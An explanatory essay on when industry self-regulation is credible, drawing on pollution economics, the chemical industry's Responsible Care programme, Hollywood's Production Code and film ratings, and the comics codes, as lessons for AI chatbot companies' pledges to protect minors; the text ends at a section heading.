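# Industry self-regulation of AI chatbots: when it is credible and when it fails

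## What self-regulation is and why a company would keep its promise

Under industry self-regulation, companies write and enforce rules for their own conduct without a law requiring them to. Film studios, comics publishers, television broadcasters and video game makers all adopted such codes or age ratings in the twentieth century, usually when legislators were threatening to regulate them. Some of those schemes held for decades, companies ignored others, and a few restricted far more than any law would have. Companies that make AI chatbots now make similar promises about users under 18 and adults in crisis. Whether they will keep those promises depends a good deal on incentives, which scholars have studied most closely in the control of industrial pollution.

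### The terms

Self-regulation can mean rules that an industry sets for its members or rules that a single company sets for itself. For example, the American chemical manufacturers' association wrote safety codes and made them a condition of membership. A *voluntary commitment* is narrower. It is a public promise a company makes about its conduct, with no legal duty behind it at the time. A chatbot company makes a voluntary commitment when it announces that it will alert parents if a teenager seems suicidal.

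In *co-regulation*, the industry writes or runs the rules and a public authority approves or can enforce them. For example, broadcasters might draft a code on advertising to children, and a regulator could fine those who breach it. It is not always clear where self-regulation ends and co-regulation begins. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2017) describes arrangements in which firms volunteer to reduce their environmental harm while a regulator encourages or supervises them. These are close to co-regulation, even though they are called voluntary agreements.

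A *legislative threat* is the prospect that a legislature will impose rules if the industry does not act. For example, a legislator might offer to drop a bill if companies adopt age ratings. A *gatekeeper* is a business that a product must pass through to reach the public, such as a cinema chain that will not show unrated films. *Capture* happens when a body that writes or enforces rules comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee, as when a ratings board is lenient with the studios whose fees pay its staff.

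### The usual arguments

Supporters of self-regulation point to speed and expertise. A trade association can amend a code in weeks, while a statute may take years, and the people who build a product generally know better than legislators how it works and where it goes wrong. For films, comics and chatbots, a private code also avoids government control of speech. Many people who would like less violence on screen do not want a government official deciding what adults may watch, and in the United States the First Amendment puts much of that decision out of the government's reach. But the constitutional limits on censorship do not bind a private body, so a voluntary code can end up stricter than any statute a court would allow.

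The first objection to self-regulation is that companies have a conflict of interest, because they write the rules and also pay to comply with them. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the Chemical Manufacturers Association began as a body to protect its members from harmful government regulation, and that chemical executives made up the board that oversaw its safety codes.

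Another problem is free riders, companies that enjoy the benefits of a scheme without bearing its costs. When one firm causes a disaster, the public tends to blame the whole industry, and Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, attributes much of the difficulty to this shared blame. Firms also share the benefits of a good reputation. Nash, writing about trade associations' environmental codes, observes that a firm can get many of the benefits of an association's work without joining. A firm with a poor record may also join to hide among better ones, which economists call adverse selection, or adopt the code on paper and skip the work, which they call moral hazard.

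An association could punish such members, but its sanctions are usually weak. Antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another. The association can still expel the worst offender, but the code then no longer applies to that company.

### Agreements made under threat

Economists have a fairly simple account of why a company would bind itself anyway. Its standard form comes from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), in which a regulator and a polluter bargain under the threat of legislation. They had analyzed the role of that threat in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997).

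SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture slides based on Charles Kolstad's textbook, sets the bargaining out as a game. The regulator offers the firm an agreement to cut its pollution by some amount, and the firm accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability *p* and otherwise does nothing. Refusal therefore has an expected cost, and the firm will accept any agreement that costs no more:

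cost of the agreement ≤ *p* × cost of the law

A firm that faces no threat of legislation (*p* = 0) will agree to nothing that costs it money. If the threat is serious, it may agree to a lot, partly because voluntary measures tend to be cheaper, since the firm can choose its own methods. If removing a tonne of pollution voluntarily costs half as much as it would under the law, and the law has a 50% chance of passing, the firm will accept up to the full amount of clean-up the law would have required.

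Segerson and Miceli show that with one firm, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. The more likely a law is, the more pollution the firm agrees to remove. If a law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level of pollution reduction that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

The same arithmetic works for a company that makes a pledge on its own initiative, with one adjustment. A pledge seldom removes the threat of a law. It makes the law less likely. Suppose a law would cost a firm 100 million dollars a year, and a pledge cuts the probability of that law from 0.5 to 0.1. The expected cost of the law falls from 50 million to 10 million, so a pledge that costs up to 40 million is worth making. Write *K* for the yearly cost of the pledge, *L* for the cost of the law, and *p* and *q* for the probability of the law without and with the pledge. The pledge is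 worth making if

*K* ≤ (*p* − *q*) × *L*

So far, making the promise and carrying it out are the same act. In practice a company can announce the pledge, enjoy the political relief and then not do the work. That costs it something only if somebody notices and the threat returns. Let *d* be the probability that somebody does. The company then has reason to keep its pledge only if

*K* ≤ *d* × (*p* − *q*) × *L*

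If the chance of notice is 0.2, breaking the pledge costs 8 million dollars in expectation. At 0.9 it costs 36 million. Here is how the choice looks for a pledge that costs 20 million a year to honour:

| What the company does | Cost of the pledge | Expected cost of the law | Total (million dollars a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no pledge | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Makes the pledge and keeps it | 20 | 10 | 30 |
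| Makes it and breaks it, chance of notice 0.2 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Makes it and breaks it, chance of notice 0.9 | 0 | 46 | 46 |

Under the same law, politics and pledge wording, a company does best to break its promise if most breaches go unnoticed and to keep it if most come to light. It gains from making the pledge in either case, so the announcement alone is poor evidence of what the company will do next.

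Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, builds this problem into the formal model. Voluntary agreements with polluters are almost never legally binding, so a regulator who catches a firm in breach can only go back to the legislature, which takes time. The firm therefore weighs a saving today against a later penalty. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a penalty of 36 million two years away is worth about 30 million now. Some firms may therefore sign without intending to comply, in order to delay legislation.

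In Glachant's model, the polluter can lobby with campaign contributions to soften whatever law the legislature passes, which also softens the punishment for breaking the agreement. The agreement never reaches the best outcome for society, but it can still do better than the law that a heavily lobbied legislature would pass. In the later version of the work, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, Glachant finds that it does better when lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator discounts the future heavily.

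### What the model leaves out

In this model the company fears only legislation, but real companies have other reasons to keep a promise. Customers may leave a firm that breaks its word. An injured person may sue and use the broken public promise as evidence. Employees who joined partly because of the promise may quit or talk to a reporter. These risks raise the cost of a breach, perhaps well above the 8 million dollars in the example. Customers and plaintiffs, like a legislature, can react only to a breach they know about, but employees may know about breaches that outsiders cannot test for.

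Rivals that do not sign give a company less reason to keep its pledge. A company that honours an expensive pledge can lose business to one that never made it, and a scandal at the rival can revive the threat of a law however well the signatory has behaved, which shrinks *p* − *q* in the formula. Segerson and Miceli found that free riding among several firms can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must meet a joint target or face a tax on emissions, and found that a sub-group of firms still has reason to take part while others free ride. Partial coverage is therefore roughly what to expect from a voluntary scheme.

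### Responsible Care: a code without sanctions

The chemical industry offers a rare chance to test these ideas with data. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

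Enforcement was gentle. Members assessed their own progress each year, their chief executives signed the results, and no outside party had to verify them. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote their study.

King and Lenox examined whether members nonetheless cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports of toxic emissions that the US Environmental Protection Agency began collecting from individual plants in 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms through 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit,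 and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

Dirtier firms were more likely to belong, as the theory of adverse selection would predict. Larger and better-known firms were too, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership sped up improvement. In their simpler regressions, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. However, that test had little data, since it could draw only on firms that joined or left during the period. The results support the conclusion that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than other firms, but they are weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

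King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but the acceleration came from non-members, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Another possibility, which would weaken the study's findings, is that members reported their emissions more carefully at the start and so looked dirtier than they were. The regressions also leave most of the variation between firms unexplained.

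The industry's total toxic emissions, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half over the period. A member company could have truthfully reported that its own emissions had fallen and cited this as proof that Responsible Care was working. A comparison with non-members was needed to show otherwise, and it was possible only because a law required both groups to report their emissions.

King and Lenox contrast this with nuclear power, where the political scientist Joseph Rees had judged self-regulation highly successful. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, dealt with a few companies that faced little economic competition. It also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet": the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could inspect plants and shut them down. The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in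 one of those cases. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to punish a company and informed enough to know when they should. They offer this as a hypothesis, and evidence from two industries can't support much more than that.

The chemical industry tightened its programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to the research that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification.

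### Oversight and threats are different things

If companies keep their pledges because they could be caught breaking them, companies under closer watch should keep more of theirs. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested something close to this on a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They examined which of the facilities that had committed to self-regulation went on to improve their compliance.

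Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors, which fits the model well. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through, which suggests that accepting promises from the worst companies is not a good way to reform them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

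Short and Toffel also found that facilities followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is hard to square with the economic model, in which the threat is the only reason to promise anything. They explain the finding by motivation: an explicit threat can undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. A more cynical explanation is that a company under direct threat will sign whatever makes the threat go away. A sanction against one facility is also different from a bill that would bind an industry. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a frightened company is a reliable one. Pressure can get a company to make a promise, but inspection seems to have more to do with whether the company keeps it.

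### Seven questions to ask of any scheme

Reviews of voluntary agreements tend to give similar advice. Bryden (2012) recommends ambitious and clearly defined targets, robust monitoring and, ideally, independent verification, and notes that some of the most effective agreements are the least voluntary, with real penalties for staying out or missing targets. Andrew King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, adds outside pressure from government or campaigning organisations, and a forum for changing the rules as a programme grows. This advice, the threat model and the record of Responsible Care can be summarised in seven questions.

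1. Threat: is there a real prospect of a law if the companies do nothing? A hearing that leads nowhere frightens nobody for long.
2. Coverage: which companies and products fall under the scheme? The ones that stay out may well be those that worried the public to begin with.
3. Gatekeeper: does any business refuse products that break the rules? A shop or cinema chain can enforce a code that the producers would not enforce against each other.
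4. Judge: who decides whether a product or a company complies, and who pays that person?
5. Measurement: who checks what companies actually do, how often, and do they publish the results? This is the *d* in the formula.
6. Sanction: what does a breach cost the company? Perfect detection achieves little if nothing follows from it.
7. Persistence: what remains once the threat fades?

The last question is easy to neglect while a scandal is fresh. In the earlier example, the pledge costs the company 20 million dollars a year. Suppose the legislature loses interest, and the chance of a law without the pledge drops from 0.5 to 0.15, while the chance with the pledge stays at 0.1. Keeping the promise now saves the company only 5 million a year in expectation, even if every breach comes to light. A company that thinks only about legislation would stop. If it carries on, something else must be keeping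 it to the promise, such as a retailer's policy, a contract, a habit among the staff or a law passed in the meantime.

### Compliance and benefit

A scheme can score well on all seven questions and still fail the people it exists to protect, because companies can follow a code without doing much good. The Responsible Care codes set out what companies should do but not what they should achieve. One code called for the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy this by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Only the first would make much difference to people living downwind.

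Compliance with a rule or promise is usually easier to measure than its effect on the people it is meant to protect. The basic measure is the compliance rate, the share of tested cases in which a company did what the rule or promise requires. For example, testers can send undercover 14-year-olds to shops to try to buy a violent video game and count how often the shops refuse. It is much harder to find out whether the children who are turned away are better off, and some of them will get the game from someone else, such as an older brother. Chatbots pose the same difficulty. A tester with a teenager's account can check whether the promised protections switch on, but finding out whether teenagers in distress come to less harm takes different evidence, gathered over a longer time and partly from data that only the company holds.

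High compliance can itself be the problem. Hollywood's Production Code tightly restricted film-makers for years, and closer compliance by the studios further limited what their audiences were allowed to see.

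## Hollywood: the Production Code and the film ratings that replaced it

American film-makers have worked under two systems of self-regulation. Under the Production Code of 1930, or Hays Code, the industry's own office decided what a film could contain. Since 1968 the industry has rated films by age and let film-makers decide their content. The Code is an unusually good test of enforcement because its text barely changed between the four years when the studios ignored it and the following two decades or so when they obeyed it.

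### The threat of state censorship

Chicago passed the first American film censorship ordinance in 1907, and other cities and several states followed. A film distributor argued that Ohio's censor board violated free speech. In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Ohio's guarantee of free speech, which closely resembled the First Amendment, did not cover films because showing them was "a business, pure and simple".

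The ruling left states free to inspect films before release and to cut or ban them. In 1921, legislators in 37 states introduced almost a hundred censorship bills. New York set up a censor board that year, and Virginia did the next. Reformers also wanted a federal film commission, and committees of the House of Representatives held hearings on the idea in 1916 and 1926.

Studios lost scenes to the boards, but they also had to deal with conflicting rules. Each board had its own standards and could change them at any time, so a national release might need a different version for every state. Sound made the problem worse, since scenes with dialogue were harder to cut than silent ones.

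In 1922 the studios formed the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, the forerunner of today's Motion Picture Association, and hired the former postmaster general Will Hays to run it for $100,000 a year. Hays asked studios to send in the plots of planned films. In 1927 a committee of studio executives listed 11 subjects to avoid and 26 to treat with care. The list was based on what local censors had been cutting and was partly a forecast of what they would do. Hays had no means of enforcing it.

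### One Code, two periods

Martin Quigley, a Catholic trade publisher, and Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, wrote the Production Code, and the studios adopted it in March 1930. It began with general principles, the first being that no film should lower its viewers' moral standards. It then listed specific rules on crime, sex, profanity, religion and other subjects.

Jason Joy, whose Studio Relations Committee applied the Code, had to review about 500 films a year with a small staff. He could not order a studio to remove anything, so he reasoned with producers and sometimes pleaded. If a producer still disagreed, a jury of other producers decided, and each of them knew that his own films might come before a similar jury. Joy passed *The Blue Angel* without changes, and a California censor then judged it indecent. In 1932 Joy left to work for Fox, one of the studios whose films he had been reviewing.

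The Depression gave studios another reason to ignore the Code, because lurid films sold tickets. In 1931 an anonymous screenwriter told *The Hollywood Reporter* that the Code was "not even a joke any more; it's just a memory".

In June 1934 the association amended its rules and created the Production Code Administration under Joseph Breen, a Catholic layman who had worked in public relations. From July, every member needed Breen's seal to release a film.

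| | 1930 to mid-1934 | From July 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Studio Relations Committee, which could only advise | Production Code Administration, which could refuse a seal |
| Appeals | Jury of Hollywood producers | The association's board in New York |
| Penalty for members | None in practice | 25,000 dollars for releasing a film without a seal |
| Cinemas | Studio-owned cinemas showed what the studios released | Studio-owned cinemas refused films without a seal |
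| Outside pressure | Mainly state and local censors | Censors and a Catholic boycott |

The boycott came from the Legion of Decency, which John McNicholas, the Archbishop of Cincinnati, founded in 1934. Its members pledged to stay away from films that offended "decency and Christian morality". The country had about 20 million Catholics, and Protestant allies joined the boycott. In Philadelphia, Cardinal Dennis Dougherty told Catholics to avoid cinemas altogether.

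A boycott could hurt the studios much sooner than a bill could, since a congregation could stop buying tickets the same week. The Legion could also easily detect a breach, because anyone with a ticket could see what a studio had released.

The fine was small compared with the cost of a major film. Exclusion from cinemas was the greater danger, because a film without a seal could not play in those owned by the five largest studios. These studios owned only about a sixth of the country's cinemas, but that included most of the first-run cinemas in the big cities, where a new film earned much of its money.

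The new office, the new penalty and the boycott arrived within months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But the studios already owned their cinemas in 1930 and ignored the Code anyway. A gatekeeper owned by the companies it is supposed to check will turn products away only when those companies want it to. The boycott seems to have given the studios a reason to enforce the Code, and their ownership of the cinemas then made it possible to hold each studio to it.

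Even then, the Code did not cover everything. Newsreels were mostly exempt, some small "Poverty Row" studios flouted it, and travelling exhibitors showed exploitation films while pretending they were moral lessons. These businesses did not depend on the big studios' cinemas.

### *Casablanca* under review

A studio usually sent its script to Breen's office before filming, sometimes in instalments. The staff replied with a letter listing the lines and scenes they objected to, and the studio sent back revised pages. The staff later watched the finished film and decided whether to grant the seal. Reviewing the script first saved the studio money, because rewriting a scene is far cheaper than reshooting it.

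When Warner Bros. submitted *Casablanca* in 1942, Breen's main objections were that the script made it too clear that Rick and Ilsa had slept together in Paris and that Captain Renault, the local police chief, demanded sex in return for exit visas. Breen's office also worried about a later scene between Rick and Ilsa in Rick's apartment, and suggested replacing a fade-out with a dissolve and keeping any bed or couch out of the scene that followed.

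Warner Bros. removed the explicit references but left strong hints of both facts. The Code also ruled out an ending in which Ilsa left her husband for Rick, so Rick sends her away with her husband in what became one of the most famous scenes in American film.

Some film-makers thought this kind of constraint improved their work. The director Edward Dmytryk later said that having to get forbidden things across deviously "made us think". That is probably true of some films, but it is a poor guide to the Code's overall effect because it leaves out the films that Breen's office stopped.

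### What the Code kept off the screen

The office forbade Warner Bros. to make a film about Nazi concentration camps. The Code prohibited unfavourable portrayals of another country's institutions and prominent people, and Breen's staff applied this rule to Germany. The same policy stopped several other anti-Nazi films.

The Code banned sexual relationships between black and white characters. It never mentioned homosexuality, but the office treated it as "sex perversion", which the rules prohibited. Sex outside marriage could not appear attractive, crime had to end in punishment, and clergymen could not be comic characters. *The Nation* pointed out in 1930 that the rules on crime, taken literally, would forbid a sympathetic film about the Boston Tea Party.

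These rules changed the plots of serious films. In Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, Maxim de Winter murders his first wife and gets away with it, but in Alfred Hitchcock's 1940 film she dies in an accident and he only hides her body. In 1940 and again in 1946, MGM dropped plans to remake *Anna Christie* because the heroine was a prostitute. Studios also withdrew films they had released before the new regime took effect, and the public never saw some of them again.

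One problem was that the Code did not distinguish by age. Its drafters accepted that adults could cope with material that would harm children, but they thought an adults-only policy would be hard to enforce. Adults therefore got films that Breen considered fit for everyone. Breen could also stop a studio from making a film at all, while a state censor could ban it only in that state.

### How the Code lost its hold

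The Supreme Court first ended the studios' control over which films their cinemas showed. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), it ruled that the major studios' combined control of production, distribution and cinemas violated antitrust law. The studios had to give up their cinemas, and the new owners could book any film they liked, including foreign films without Code approval. One such film, Vittorio De Sica's *Bicycle Thieves*, reached the United States in 1949.

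The legal threat weakened four years later. The distributor Joseph Burstyn had imported *The Miracle*, a short film by Roberto Rossellini that some Catholics took as a mockery of the Nativity, and New York revoked its licence as "sacrilegious". In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), the Court unanimously overturned New York's decision and held that the First Amendment protects films after all. In 1961 the Court still upheld Chicago's power to require films to be submitted for inspection before they were shown, and it turned firmly against local censorship only in the following years.

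In 1953 United Artists released Otto Preminger's *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal, the first time a member of the association had openly defied Breen by distributing a film. The film was a comedy about a young woman who tells her suitors she intends to stay a virgin until marriage. It succeeded at the box office, which showed other companies that they could do without the seal.

Meanwhile, television offered families free entertainment at home under an even stricter code, so cinemas needed something that viewers could not get on television. In terms of the threat model, complying with the Production Code was becoming more expensive as its benefit shrank.

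It is surprising, then, that the Code lasted until 1968. Studios mostly used loopholes rather than openly defying it. Columbia had agreed not to distribute films without a seal, but the agreement did not mention subsidiaries, so in 1956 the studio bought a small distributor to release the French film *And God Created Woman*. That year the association relaxed the rules on adultery, prostitution and interracial relationships. In the mid-1960s it voted six to three to allow nude scenes in *The Pawnbroker*, a drama about a Holocaust survivor, as an exception, on condition that the producers shortened them slightly. In 1966 MGM released *Blowup* without a seal under the name of a company it had invented for the purpose.

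The surviving local censors and habit probably explain part of this delay. The end of the Code also unexpectedly weakened the protection of animals on film sets. The American Humane Association had relied on the Hays office for its right to monitor their treatment, and it lost that access when the office closed. Cruelty increased, and the association did not get back onto sets until 1980.

### From approving films to rating them

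Jack Valenti, who became head of the association in 1966, disliked the Code and began work on a system of age ratings. In April 1968 two Supreme Court decisions gave the industry another reason to hurry. In *Ginsberg v. New York*, the Court upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who had sold a 16-year-old magazines that were legal for adults. In *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, it struck down a city ordinance that classified films as unsuitable for children under 16, but only because the standards were too vague. A city with clearer standards could presumably enforce such an ordinance.

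The industry's ratings took effect that November. G films were for everyone and M films for mature audiences. Children under 16 needed a parent or guardian to see an R film and could not see an X film. Chicago's police had begun something similar in 1914, issuing "pink permits" for films that only people over 21 could see.

M became PG in the early 1970s. In 1984 parents complained about frightening scenes in two PG films, *Gremlins* and *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, and the association created PG-13, which warns parents but lets children in alone. In 1990 the association replaced X with NC-17. It had never registered X as a trademark, so pornographers had used it to label their own films, and it had become a stigma for other films.

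The association did register the other symbols, and anyone who uses them without permission now infringes a trademark. This gives a voluntary scheme some legal force, even outside the cinema. In March 2026, for example, Meta agreed to limit its references to PG-13 for Instagram's teen accounts, the Classification and Rating Administration announced.

### Who rates the films and who pays

The Classification and Rating Administration is a division of the Motion Picture Association, which runs the rating system jointly with the cinema owners' trade body. The association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) require raters to be parents with no other connection to the entertainment industry. They must have a child between five and fifteen when they join, and ordinary raters can serve for up to seven years.

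A group of raters watches the finished film, and each votes on a rating. After a discussion led by a senior rater, they decide by majority. Their task is to choose the rating that most American parents would choose, not to judge whether the film is good or would harm a child.

The association's members must submit every film they intend for American cinemas. Other companies can release films unrated, but most cinemas prefer rated films, according to the Classification and Rating Administration's *Frequently asked questions*. Most cinemas also enforce the age limits at the door, and the Federal Trade Commission has used undercover teenagers to test how reliably they do so.

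If a distributor breaks the rules, the heads of the two trade bodies can revoke a film's rating or suspend the company from the system for up to 90 days. Every released copy must be identical to the one the raters saw. This would be hard to require under the film-style ratings some people propose for AI systems.

Film companies fund the rating system through fees, which rise with the cost of the film and the distributor's annual income. The largest studios therefore pay the most, which seems to create a risk of capture. A studio that dislikes its rating cannot take the film to a rival board that uses the same symbols, which closes one common route to capture. The rules also exclude the association's members from decisions on individual films. But the association's chairman appoints the head of the rating board, with the cinema owners' agreement, and that person chooses the raters and decides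 whether they stay.

A company that objects to a rating can cut the film and resubmit it, or appeal. Representatives of studios and cinema chains hold most of the places on the appeals board, although the rules also provide for independent film companies and a few outside organisations. No one may hear an appeal in which their own company has an interest. The members watch the film, then the company and the rating board each speak for up to fifteen minutes and may reply. The members can overturn a rating only if they think it "clearly erroneous", which takes a two-thirds majority in a secret ballot, according to the cinema listings site BigScreen. The appeals board overturned the R rating of *Asteroid City* in 2023 and upheld that of *The 4:30 Movie* in 2024.

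Only the company behind the film can appeal its rating, and only for a less restrictive one. A parents' group that considers a rating too lenient has no right to a hearing. Because the appeals board can only loosen ratings, standards could become more lenient over many years.

Companies have good reason to appeal a restrictive rating because it costs them money. Law Journal Newsletters (2011) explained that television stations generally would not show advertisements for an NC-17 film before 10 p.m., print advertising was harder to place, and some cinemas were reluctant to show the film. Unlike Breen's office, the raters do not order cuts, but a director whose contract requires an R rating may have to make them anyway.

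### The anonymous raters

The association names the head of the rating board and the senior raters, but keeps the other raters' identities secret. It says this protects them from pressure by film companies and the public. The concern is reasonable, because one vote can affect the income of a very expensive film, and the raters are ordinary parents who may not want studio lawyers or angry campaigners contacting them.

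Critics usually complain that outsiders cannot check whether the raters are who the association says they are. For his documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006), Kirby Dick hired a private investigator to identify them. He reported that several had no children under 18, although the association had described the board as parents of school-age children. The current rules require raters to leave once all their children have turned 21, so a rater's youngest child may be an adult.

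The raters' ballots and the appeal hearings are also secret. The press cannot attend the hearings, and nobody may record them. The need to protect individuals is a weaker justification for this secrecy. The association could publish the votes without names, or name raters after they leave, so that outsiders could look for patterns but not lobby anyone in advance.

### Ratings creep

Critics have long suspected the raters of *ratings creep*, gradually allowing stronger content under the same age rating. In a study published in 2004, Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health tested for this. They compared the official ratings of 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003 with descriptions of their content from Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!, two independent review services for parents.

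The Harvard Crimson reported that violence and sex had increased in PG films, while PG-13 films had more violence, sex and profanity, and R films had more sex and profanity. Thompson told the Harvard Gazette (2004) that films now contained "significantly more violence, sex, and profanity on average" than films with the same rating ten years earlier. The study depends on the two review services having kept their standards steady over the period. It would overstate the increase if their reviewers had become more sensitive, and understate it if they had become less so.

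The National Catholic Register's *'Ratings Creep'* objected to one much-repeated example, in which news reports described the PG-rated film *The Santa Clause* as milder than its G-rated sequel. The Register's critic pointed out that the original contained risqué jokes and a storyline about divorce that might upset children more than anything in the sequel. This is a fair point about how hard it is to compare two films, but it does little to weaken a trend across 1,906 films.

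Brad Bushman and colleagues (2013) focused on gun violence. They randomly chose half of the 30 highest-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2012, 945 in all. Trained coders divided the films into five-minute segments and recorded violent sequences, including any in which a character fired a handheld gun to hurt or kill. Hunting and heavy weapons did not count. Of the 420 films released since 1985, 94 per cent had at least one violent segment, and the Los Angeles Times' *Violence surging in PG-13 films, new study finds* (2013) reported 783 segments with gun violence.

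In 1985, the first full year of PG-13, films with that rating had about as much gun violence as G and PG films. By 2012 the amount had more than tripled and was higher than in R films, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013). A follow-up by the same group, *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015*, reports that the rise continued. It describes the earlier increase as more than a doubling, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

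This is strong evidence that PG-13 films changed, but weaker evidence that the raters' standards did. SHOOT's *Study Finds PG-13 Gun Violence Rivals R Movies* noted that the researchers looked only at the most popular films and did not judge whether a scene had a cautionary message. The count also doesn't distinguish bloodless shoot-outs from gory ones. If the raters had always allowed bloodless shooting in PG-13 films, and studios made more action films of that kind because teenagers could buy tickets to them, gun violence would have risen without any change in the raters' standards.

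*The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* deals better with this problem because it measured how explicit the violence and sex were in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. Films whose violence would once have earned an R increasingly received a PG-13, but there was no similar shift for sex.

The wording of the rules may help to explain the difference. More than brief nudity requires at least a PG-13, and in a PG-13 film it generally cannot be sexual. A second use of one of the harsher sexual swear words normally means an R, unless two-thirds of the raters vote otherwise. A PG-13 film can contain almost any violence that is "generally not both realistic and extreme or persistent". Anyone can count swear words, but raters have to judge whether a battle is extreme, and their judgement can drift a little each year without anybody breaking a rule.

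More recent work has not settled whether the raters have become more lenient. In a study published in December 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania searched the dialogue of 166,534 films released between 1970 and 2020 for verbs such as "kill" and "murder", and found that characters talk about killing more than they used to. But this trend is across films in general, and the raters may have given stricter ratings to the films with more talk of killing.

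Valenti called the Harvard study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society's standards had stayed the same for decades. The association still takes this view, and says it wants current parents as raters so that ratings change as parents' sensitivities do. On this account, a film can be more violent than earlier films with the same rating and still be correctly rated, if parents have become more tolerant of violence.

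That defence is coherent, and the association's own polling can help test it. For the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), a polling firm surveyed 1,502 parents of children aged 5 to 16 in November 2025. Ninety-one per cent found the ratings helpful, 83 per cent found them accurate, and 85 per cent had seen no wrongly rated film in the past year. Among the 220 parents who had seen one, 72 per cent said a rating was too soft and 12 per cent said it was too harsh.

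In the same poll, 63 per cent of parents considered gun violence inappropriate for a PG-13 film. Gun violence is common in popular PG-13 films, so this result is evidence against the claim that the ratings reflect what most parents think. But "gun violence" is a vague phrase, and parents may picture something worse than the shooting in a typical superhero film. Many of the same parents evidently watch these films with their children and consider the ratings accurate.

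In 2025 the association published a more detailed guide to what each rating allows, including how much violence a PG film may contain. Scott Young, a ratings consultant who had spent more than 30 years on the board, called it "the most information that they've ever given out", the Deseret News (2025) reported. With more of the standards in writing, outsiders should notice more easily when the raters depart from them.

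## The Comics Code of 1954

American comics publishers tried twice to regulate themselves, with codes loosely modelled on Hollywood's Production Code. The first, in 1948, lapsed within about two years. The second, in 1954, soon covered most of the industry and for decades shaped what comics could contain. Its rules were longer and stricter, but paid staff also read comics before they went to print, and wholesalers turned away comics without the code's seal.

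### The 1948 code

By 1948 publishers were selling about 50 million comics a month, and an association of prosecutors wanted laws against selling the more violent ones to children. The legal threat was weaker than it looked, because that March the Supreme Court had struck down a New York obscenity law for vagueness in *Winters v. New York*. Moore explains in *Illustrated, Incitive, and Indecent* (2023) that states then had to define much more precisely what they were banning.

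In July some of the publishers formed the Association of Comics Magazine Publishers and adopted six rules that prohibited, among other things, scenes of sadistic torture and humorous treatment of divorce. The association failed to attract most of the industry, according to the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955). Only twelve major publishers joined, and they produced a third of the country's comics. Many of the others published no crime or horror and saw no need for a code. Helen Meyer, vice-president of Dell, told senators that crime publishers would have used her company "as an umbrella", because parents would have seen the same seal on both companies' comics.

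Dell stayed out of the voluntary scheme to avoid lending its good name to the worst companies, though the usual worry is that the worst companies themselves will stay out. Members then began to leave, some because of old rivalries and William Gaines of EC Comics because he would not meet the standards. In 1950 the association ran short of money and stopped reviewing comics. The remaining members kept printing the seal, and senators later found it on violent crime and horror comics that nobody had checked.

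### The alarm over crime and horror

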